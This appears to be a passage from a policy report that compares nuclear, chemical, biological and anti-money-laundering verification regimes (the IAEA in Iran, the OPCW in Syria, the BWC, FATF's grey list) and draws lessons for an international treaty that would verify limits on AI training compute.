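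On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA suspended its work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

UN penalties followed in September. The 2015 deal contained a "snapback" clause, meant to restore UN sanctions automatically so that no member of the Security Council could veto them, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Britain, France and Germany used the clause, and they and the United States hold that the old sanctions returned. Russia and China deny that the three governments had the right to use it and maintain that the sanctions have ended.

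The clause kept Russia and China from vetoing the decision, but it could not make them carry it out. In September 2026 they vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, although 11 members of the Council voted for it, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States then announced plans for a monitoring panel outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The American ambassador accused Russia of supplying Iran with fighter aircraft. Automatic penalties in an AI treaty would likewise work only if the important suppliers were willing to impose them.

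### Iran without inspections

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left the IAEA not knowing where the uranium was. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had missed, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board asked for fuller reports on the uranium stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

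The agency had to fall back on satellite pictures, as in SALT. In February 2026 it told Iran that commercial satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its verification work for a second time. By June it had returned to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power plant.

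Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September, but in a report on 13 November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, and by then it had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of it for seventeen months.

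The four Western powers pressed Iran again at the Board on 19 November and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand to inspect the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks on them (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

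Iran has an obvious interest in hiding the uranium, but it also has some reason to fear inspections. It told the agency in February that normal safeguards would conflict with its "essential security considerations" while the threat of attack continued. Inspectors who located the surviving uranium would also show Israel and the United States where to strike next. Coe and Vaynman argue that the transparency needed for arms control can endanger the inspected state, and this case fits their argument closely. Neutral staff only partly reduce the danger, because the agency reports its findings to a Board on which Iran's enemies may sit.

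The Board was slow to take its one strong step, referral to the UN Security Council. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report this to the Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China against. It had postponed the report at successive meetings to give Iran time to change course, and the Western powers told the other members that the delay had not improved cooperation, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Pressure had not worked either, since Iran had responded to the November resolution by cancelling the Cairo agreement. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), an analyst at the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action.

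An opposition group and inspectors detected Iran's violations, and the IAEA Board found Iran in violation twice, in the 2000s and in 2025. The UN Security Council acted on the first finding. After the second, Israel and the United States attacked Iran without the Council's authorization, which ended most of the inspections.

### What an AI agency could copy

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three main tasks: developing safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and sharing its benefits. Each government would require companies to report large training runs and assess their risks, and the agency would check that no government was undercutting the others.

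Belfield expects the agency to grow by stages, as the IAEA did. At first its staff would only compare companies' published safety policies with the rules and with independent findings. This would not catch a secret training run. Later they might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The staff would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was working on. The last stage would be visits to data centres.

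The accounting should transfer well to AI chips. Chips can be counted, so a discrepancy of 10,000 chips could not be the kind of measurement error that occurs at plutonium plants. They also come from fewer suppliers. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A companion treaty in the proposal would register each advanced chip under a unique identity and later add random audits.

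The weak point would be each state's first declaration, which would have to account for chips already sold, and companies have sold millions. North Korea's first declaration was also the one that IAEA inspectors did not believe, and they had americium measurements to check it against. If about a million chips remained untraced, as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, an honest government might be unable to prove that its list was complete.

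An AI agency could also define a significant quantity of computing. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish it in about 29 days, so the detection-time goal would have to be well under that. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, but if computing requirements halved every year, as in the earlier example, the significant quantity would be under 9 million chip-hours after three years. The same site could then finish in less than four days, and no system of periodic visits could detect the run in time.

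### No traces of a training run

Critics have objected that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible software. Belfield replies that training a model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible. By 2030, if growth continues, the largest training runs could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. An agency could monitor these runs as the IAEA monitors centrifuges.

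The reply is reasonable for a run of that size, which would be hard to hide, but a run at a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far smaller. Belfield also accepts that the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

The reply does not address evidence left after the event. Inspectors learned from dust in Iran and waste in North Korea about work that had finished years before. Chips carry no such residue, so if an operator trains a forbidden model, deletes the logs and goes back to answering customers' questions, the hardware looks the same as if the training had never happened.

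Gaps in inspectors' access would do more harm under an AI agreement than they do in nuclear safeguards. If Iran readmits the inspectors, they can weigh the remaining uranium and try to reconstruct what happened to the rest. AI inspectors who returned after seventeen months could count the chips but not recover what the chips had computed. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s could have completed seventeen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. An AI agreement might sensibly treat any long interruption of monitoring as a violation, whatever its cause.

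### Judging the model by its record

Another objection is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield concedes that there is no scientific consensus about future systems but sees remarkable agreement among the main states that they could threaten national security. Testing new models would also produce evidence over time. The IAEA's history partly supports this reply, since its early safeguards were narrow and its members later extended them. But governments that agree AI is dangerous may want to lead in developing it as much as they want to limit it.

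Belfield also answers a critic who thinks the IAEA model has "already failed". He writes that, by most assessments, the agency has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. It is unfair to judge it only by Iraq, North Korea and Iran, because most members of the NPT have never given serious cause for suspicion. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. It is hard to say how much of this is due to inspectors, because American alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and many states' lack of interest in one must explain a good deal.

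*Governing dual-use technologies* likewise concludes that robust inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA. The survey's only example of a safeguards violation is Iran, which fits this conclusion poorly because an opposition group, rather than inspectors, made the first disclosure. North Korea would have been a better example of effective inspection.

The NPT has so far kept some value for its other members despite a few secret bombs. But if a single violation of an AI limit could be catastrophic, an agency that kept 180 states in compliance but missed violations by three would not be good enough.

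Belfield would have chip exporters, rather than the Security Council, punish violators. Under his companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the AI agency had certified its national regulation. Exporters could refuse a sale without a Security Council vote, so neither Russia nor China could veto the penalty. Most countries depend on imported chips, so the threat would be serious for them.

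Withholding chips would be a much weaker penalty against the two states that matter most, China and the United States. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a further refusal would take away less, although an offer to lift the restrictions might be a strong incentive to join. American companies design most of the chips. Taiwanese and Dutch companies control other chokepoints in the supply chain, but their governments would be very unlikely to cut off the country that protects them. The agreement could end up like the NPT, with strict inspection for most states and exemption for the most powerful.

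## The chemical and biological weapons conventions: one with inspectors, one without

Two treaties allow a rough comparison of how states behave with and without inspectors, which the IAEA's record cannot provide. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, each ban a class of weapons whose ingredients also have peaceful uses. Almost every state belongs to both. Only the CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

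Comparing the two conventions does not cleanly isolate the effect of inspections, because the weapons and the political circumstances also differed. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, and making it leaves residues that a laboratory can identify. A weapons scientist can grow a pathogen from a single vial, in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and disinfect everything afterwards. This is partly why states never agreed on inspections for pathogens. States also wrote the BWC while the Soviet Union still refused to admit foreign inspectors, and finished the CWC after the Soviet Union had admitted them under the INF Treaty.

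### A ban that nobody checked

Members of the BWC promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A state that suspects another of breaking this promise can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Since 1987, members have also been expected to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports and many states do not file them. The treaty has 187 members. Its support unit was not set up until 2006 and, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, has three full-time staff.

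The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and began a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, in 1973. The programme employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but no treaty body could inspect the site, and outside scientists argued about the cause for over a decade.

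Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Detection therefore took about 16 years, four times as long as for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

*Governing dual-use technologies* blames this on the lack of verification. That is plausible for Sverdlovsk, where inspectors could have taken samples from the victims and the soil within weeks. It is less certain for the rest of the programme, because inspectors who visited only declared vaccine plants might have missed it, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret work. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to reciprocal inspections of their biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

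### The protocol of 2001 and the talks since

BWC members tried to add verification after the Cold War. Experts began studying possible measures in 1991, and negotiators then drafted a binding protocol with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks ended because they needed consensus.

The American government gave two main reasons. The first was that the protocol would not work. Ambassador Donald Mahley said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The second was that visits could expose American companies' proprietary information. Inspections intrusive enough to answer the first objection would strengthen the second, much as Coe and Vaynman's argument predicts.

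States put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's August 2026 session. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification arrangements, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. By the end, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but no state is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text.

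The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group agrees on the draft, on verification it would only set up another working group to discuss what arrangements might cover, so an inspectorate is still a long way off.

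CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention more credit than its critics do, noting that biological weapons have not become widespread in half a century. The ban probably helped, but so did the weapons' drawbacks, since a disease can infect the side that releases it. States have fewer such practical reasons to forgo advanced AI.

### How inspectors check a private industry

The CWC bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine how closely inspectors watch them.

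| Schedule | What it lists | Examples | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weapons agents and ingredients with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | Each state may hold at most 1 tonne, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants declare them above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and accept inspections above ten times that amount |
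| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspections above 200 tonnes |

The OPCW has no direct authority over chemical companies. Each member state must pass a law that requires its companies to declare these chemicals and admit inspectors, and must set up a national authority to collect the declarations. The inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative. It counts over 5,500 inspections of all kinds between April 1997 and June 2014. In that time inspectors visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. At that pace they would need about 43 years to visit every site once, although they visit the riskier plants more often.

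Companies worried about their trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors can learn. In a challenge inspection, which one state requests against another, the host can cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. This lets an inspector discover that a pesticide plant also makes a nerve agent without learning the pesticide's recipe. Inspectors must also keep what they learn confidential.

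These protections helped win industry support. American chemical manufacturers backed the CWC in the 1990s, whereas the American pharmaceutical industry opposed the routine visits in the BWC protocol. The chemical manufacturers also backed the CWC because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

The OPCW employs about 500 people and has an annual budget of about $91 million. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared, most of it Russian and American. The BWC has no comparable record of verified destruction. Russia destroyed the declared chemical stockpile it had inherited from the Soviet Union in front of foreign inspectors, but nobody has similarly verified what happened to the Soviet biological weapons.

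### The challenge inspection

Under the CWC, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, at about 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse. *Governing dual-use technologies* explains that the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within a 12-hour review period. That takes 31 votes, so no single member has a veto.

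No state demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first quarter-century, and none appears to have done so since. The OPCW has practised for one, including with a trial inspection in the United States in 2001. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty without demanding a challenge inspection.

A state has reasons to hesitate before demanding an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, the accused might demand an inspection in return, and if inspectors find nothing, they will appear to have cleared a guilty state. If the inspection goes ahead, the treaty allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. That may not be long enough to clean a nerve-agent plant, but an AI company could stop a training run and delete the logs in minutes.

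The United States has also weakened challenge inspections through its 1998 law implementing the treaty, which lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. This contradicts the central promise of these inspections, that no state can refuse one. Other states could cite the law if Washington demanded to inspect their sites.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after an attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection under the convention instead of bombing three sites within a week. An inspection would have been a good test of the procedure, but inspectors would still have needed to know where to look, and Syria later turned out to have had many more suspicious sites than it declared.

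### Syria's declaration and the later attacks

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that Syria joined under American and Russian pressure, and that joining averted threatened Western air strikes.

The first results in Syria were impressive. During the civil war, other states removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals from the country in 2014 and had them destroyed. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

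But the declaration was incomplete, and Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. They dropped chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules because it has so many civilian uses, and they still had sarin. The OPCW's inspectors noticed gaps in the declaration from 2014 onwards and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. They could therefore report that Syria's account was unreliable even though they could not find the missing weapons, whereas the BWC provides no comparable declaration to check.

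At first the OPCW could establish whether a chemical attack had taken place but could not name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible, and the team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. That October and November Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate, and the team closed.

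In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its new team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

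In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and explain the gaps. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against. No member had received this penalty before, and it came four years after the attacks. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension "largely symbolic".

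So the inspectorate monitored and judged violations more effectively than the Security Council wanted, but it had little power to punish them. Its member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend sanctions or refer the case to the Security Council, but in this case referral returned it to the governments that had already used their vetoes.

### What inspectors found after Assad

The larger change came in December 2024, when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. The new government invited the inspectors in, and they began visiting suspicious sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. By April 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 of them, but they had settled only 7 of the 26 issues.

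In May 2026 they announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (AP, 2026). These weapons had evaded an active inspectorate for over twelve years, nearly as long as Biopreparat evaded a treaty that had no inspectorate. But the inspectors had known that something was missing, and they had a list of questions ready when a cooperative government took power. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 munitions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

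Syria regained its voting rights in July 2026. The 2021 decision had required it to complete a set of measures first, but in November 2025 the members agreed that the Executive Council could take "any progress" into account. By April Syria had completed none of the measures. DW reported that the Council restored the rights by consensus. The change was sensible, since the original condition would have punished a new government for its predecessor's secrecy. An AI treaty would need similar discretion over when to lift its penalties.

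### Small quantities, powerful members and unpaid dues

Verified destruction of a large stockpile does not rule out a small one. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Britain says Russian operatives used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in an attack in England in 2018 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, November 2026). Russia denies this. The attack required only a few grams, too little for any system of industrial inspections to find reliably.

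The British statement also accuses Russia of using riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops, which the CWC forbids in war, and asks other members to let the OPCW identify those responsible. So far, members have punished Russia mainly by keeping it off the Executive Council. The Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET reported in *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that Russia lost the vote for a third time in November 2025. This has reduced Russia's influence somewhat but has apparently not changed its conduct on the battlefield.

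Members can also weaken the inspectorate by not paying for it. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said a quarter of the year's budget was missing and operational work would pause in December. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October, and the pause could halt the OPCW's work in Syria. If an AI inspectorate depended on the United States and China for most of its money, either country could easily obstruct it without breaking any rule.

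### Lessons for AI companies

The OPCW shows that an international inspectorate can work inside a large private industry that sells mostly harmless products. An AI inspectorate might have fewer places to visit, since the world had fewer data centres above 10 MW in 2023 than chemical sites declared by states.

The schedules could also be a useful model. States could reserve frequent inspections for sites capable of the largest training runs, require declarations from medium-sized sites and leave the rest alone. Inspectors could restrict their questions to compliance, as they do in a chemical plant. This would be harder with AI, because inspectors have no test of a run's size as direct as a chemical analyser's test for a listed substance.

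The lists would need to change much faster. CWC members added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only after the 2018 attack, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. If the computing needed for a given AI capability halves every year, as assumed earlier, it would fall to about a fifth in that time. A treaty could avoid the delay by lowering the ceiling automatically or by letting a technical committee set it.

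The OPCW has begun to consider AI, though mainly as a tool for chemistry. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), by a temporary working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, finds that AI can speed up the search for ways to make a chemical and predict how toxic it will be. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a weapon. Automated laboratories operated remotely might also remove some of the signs inspectors now look for, such as the presence of skilled chemists.

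The working group recommends that the OPCW keep monitoring the technology, work with outside experts and share warning signs of misuse with governments. It also sees uses for AI in verification, such as checking declarations for inconsistencies, as long as people make the decisions. It does not propose limits on AI models.

The OPCW could not impose such limits anyway. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the organisation cannot make an AI company submit its safety tests for review, reveal their results or consult the OPCW before releasing a model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do their own testing and employ their own weapons specialists, who answer to company management. The OPCW met Google DeepMind, IBM and Accenture in April 2024 (AiXist Consortium, 2025), but companies attend such meetings by choice.

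Sofi wants to require companies to disclose their tests for weapons risks to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. Some companies may not object much. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, it argued that such promises do not work unless competitors make them too. Chemical manufacturers similarly had less to fear from inspections that their foreign rivals also had to accept.

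States might not need a new treaty to start. The CWC already requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from helping anyone make chemical weapons. A government could cite this duty to make AI companies test whether their models give such help, and could then pass the results to the OPCW. This would cover only one kind of misuse, and the OPCW would still depend on the American and Chinese governments to compel the companies that matter most.

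## Money-laundering rules: national regulators policing each other

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works through national laws, but it has no treaty and no inspectors of its own. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to make it harder for criminals to move money through banks, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. FATF and its regional partner bodies include more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

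### Peer evaluation and two public lists

FATF's standards are 40 recommendations without legal force. For example, FATF recommends that each country make money laundering a crime and require its banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments.

Countries evaluate each other. A team of officials from several countries studies another country's laws and visits to question its regulators, police and banks. The team rates whether the laws match the recommendations and, separately, whether they work in practice. The members then discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting. The process is slow, and Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, expect the current round, which began in late 2025, to take nearly six years.

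A country with weak results must report back on its progress, and FATF can put the worst performers on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The black list covers more serious cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). FATF asks governments to have their banks take extra care with business from all three, and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It has also warned Vietnam, which is on the grey list, that it expects tangible improvements by February 2027.

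Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks often penalise the listed country in practice. A bank that handles payments for a listed country has to spend more on checks and is more likely to get into trouble with its own regulator, so it may drop the business. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. It depends partly on governments, because domestic law sets banks' duties. For instance, American banks that hold accounts for foreign banks must assess how well the foreign country controls money laundering. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which includes 88 per cent of those on FATF's lists, according to *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* by the law firm White & Case.

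### Côte d'Ivoire, from listing to removal

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024 because of weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit payments. The government agreed to an action plan and strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information about who owns companies, cooperated more with foreign investigators and brought more prosecutions. On 19 June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete, which allowed a visit to check that the reforms were in use and likely to last. FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

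No treaty obliged Côte d'Ivoire to do any of this. But it belongs to an eight-country currency union and has a regional stock exchange in Abidjan, so it had a lot to lose if foreign banks became wary.

### What grey-listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to measure that loss. They collected quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. In simplified form, their model is

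capital inflow = α × grey-listed + controls + the country's usual level + error,

where the inflow is a share of quarterly GDP and α is the effect of grey-listing. The hard part is choosing the controls, since a weak economy could reduce inflows and also make a listing more likely. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidates. They used a machine-learning method, double-selection lasso, to pick out the variables that best predict inflows and those that best predict grey-listing, and then estimated α with both groups held constant.

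Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5). For a country that produces $80 billion a year, or $20 billion a quarter, inflows would fall by about $1.5 billion each quarter.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Grey-listing observations make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data. Kida and Paetzold also count a listing as lasting from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, so the estimate includes declines that began before the listing and may have had other causes. The estimated effect falls to 4.8 per cent if they count one quarter on each side, and rises to 8.2 per cent if they count four.

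Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, find a much smaller effect of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $260 million to $520 million for the same country. They also find a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of listing. Removal from the list restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in those most open to trade and foreign capital.

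In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Their main result, as Kida and Paetzold report it, was that the number of payments sent to a listed country fell by 7 to 10 per cent. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence of effects on trade.

Some researchers doubt that the lists do much financial harm. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-examined the models behind the claim that investors flee listed countries. Their later tests on four measures of financial flows found no correlation between listing and harm. The smaller estimates are probably safer to rely on than the IMF paper's, but a government may still change its laws if it expects to lose foreign money.

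### New laws and old habits

A change in the law is easier to see than a change in behaviour. In October 2026 FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these countries lack trained staff, so the low ratings are not necessarily a sign of bad faith. FATF has agreed to adapt its assessments for these countries.

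East Asia gives clearer evidence of governments that only pretended to comply. *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) describes Andrew Walter's study of the region after its financial crisis in the late 1990s. Governments that needed IMF loans adopted international standards for banks and companies, but politicians kept control of supposedly independent regulators, who ignored violations by well-connected banks. Walter calls this "mock compliance". The IMF, which was checking the reforms, knew too little about local conditions and had reasons not to declare a borrower in breach.

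FATF now rates effectiveness separately, which should make mock compliance harder. But nobody has shown that its lists reduce money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say their study measures the pressure on governments, not its effect on crime.

### The theory of transgovernmental networks

Slaughter, a scholar of international law, offers an account of compliance that depends less on penalties. Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was separating into courts, regulators and other parts, each forming a network with its foreign counterparts. *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) explains how such networks could govern without a world government. Regulators cannot command each other, so they rely on persuasion, training and reputation within the network. But once a regulator has been persuaded, it can use its ordinary legal powers at home.

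The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, trains hundreds of foreign regulators a year. When a foreign regulator lacks the power to cooperate, the SEC generally asks it to obtain a new law. Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, studied networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators. He found that they spread rules from stronger states to weaker ones and help the weaker states build the capacity to comply. He expected networks to supplement treaties rather than replace them.

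Pierre-Hugues Verdier thinks such accounts are too optimistic. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, a 2009 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, he argues that regulators answer to their own governments and industries, so they will not sacrifice domestic interests for the common good. They usually control only one subject, so they cannot trade a concession on banking for one on, say, agriculture. Their networks also cannot properly monitor members or punish those that break the rules.

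Verdier accepts that networks of regulators are good at coordination. In its 2010 financial year, the SEC asked foreign authorities for help 605 times and answered 457 requests from abroad. These arrangements need little enforcement because almost everyone gains from catching fraudsters. Problems start when a government would gain by breaking the rules.

### Bank capital before 2008

Verdier's main test is the Basel Committee, a network of central banks and bank supervisors founded after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974. Its best-known rules set the minimum capital a bank must have, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses.

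Suppose a bank lends 100 and earns a profit of 1. If its owners must put in 8, their return is 12.5 per cent. If their regulator lets them put in 4, the return is 25 per cent, but a loss of 5 will now make the bank insolvent. Every country may prefer all banks to be safe, yet each can help its own banks by relaxing the rule. Verdier calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

The Committee's 1988 accord raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. But over time, banks persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Committee could do little about it. A revised accord, Basel II, relied more heavily on the banks' own methods of measuring risk. The British bank Northern Rock failed in 2007, and the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis* notes that all three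 had been considered fully compliant with Basel II.

This supports the argument of Downs and colleagues that good compliance may only show that the rules demand little. Whether a central authority would have helped is less clear, because inspectors applying the same rules would have approved Lehman Brothers too. Verdier would presumably answer that the rules were weak because the industry had so much influence over the regulators who wrote them. A central body might have resisted that influence better, or given the banks a single place to lobby.

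A defender of networks answered Verdier on the same blog, in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). The defender argues that critics should compare networks with treaties, which states also break or ignore, rather than with perfect compliance. The defender also considers coordination valuable in its own right, but concedes that the Basel Committee had almost no response to the financial crisis and that the G20's political leaders had to take over.

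### When markets supply the penalty

Verdier finds it illogical to expect markets to punish violators of capital rules when a network cannot, though this is another common reply. It assumes that investors should avoid badly regulated banks. But regulators set a minimum because owners profit from taking too much risk, while depositors and lenders expect the government to rescue them. If investors already punished banks for holding too little capital, the rule would be unnecessary.

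Money laundering is different because the bank that imposes the penalty is usually not the one that profits from the violation. A bank in New York that stops serving a bank in a listed country gives up a few fees and avoids a possible fine. It will refuse the business if

qF > m,

where m is the profit, q is the chance of a fine and F is its size. If the profit is $10,000 and the chance of a fine is 2 per cent, any fine above $500,000 is enough.

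FATF is also more than a network of regulators. Verdier describes it as a club that powerful governments use to pressure offshore financial centres, because the regulators' own networks could not. Its success therefore only partly supports Slaughter's theory. It shows that states can enforce rules without a central inspectorate if the strongest states want the rules enforced against others.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

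FATF's lists depend on powerful governments facing a common threat. Few governments openly favour drug cartels or terrorists, and most would also like to keep AI weapons away from them. A compute cap is harder because the American and Chinese governments would mainly worry about each other. A country usually gets onto the grey list for being lax with private criminals, but the violator of a cap might be the government itself or a company it supports.

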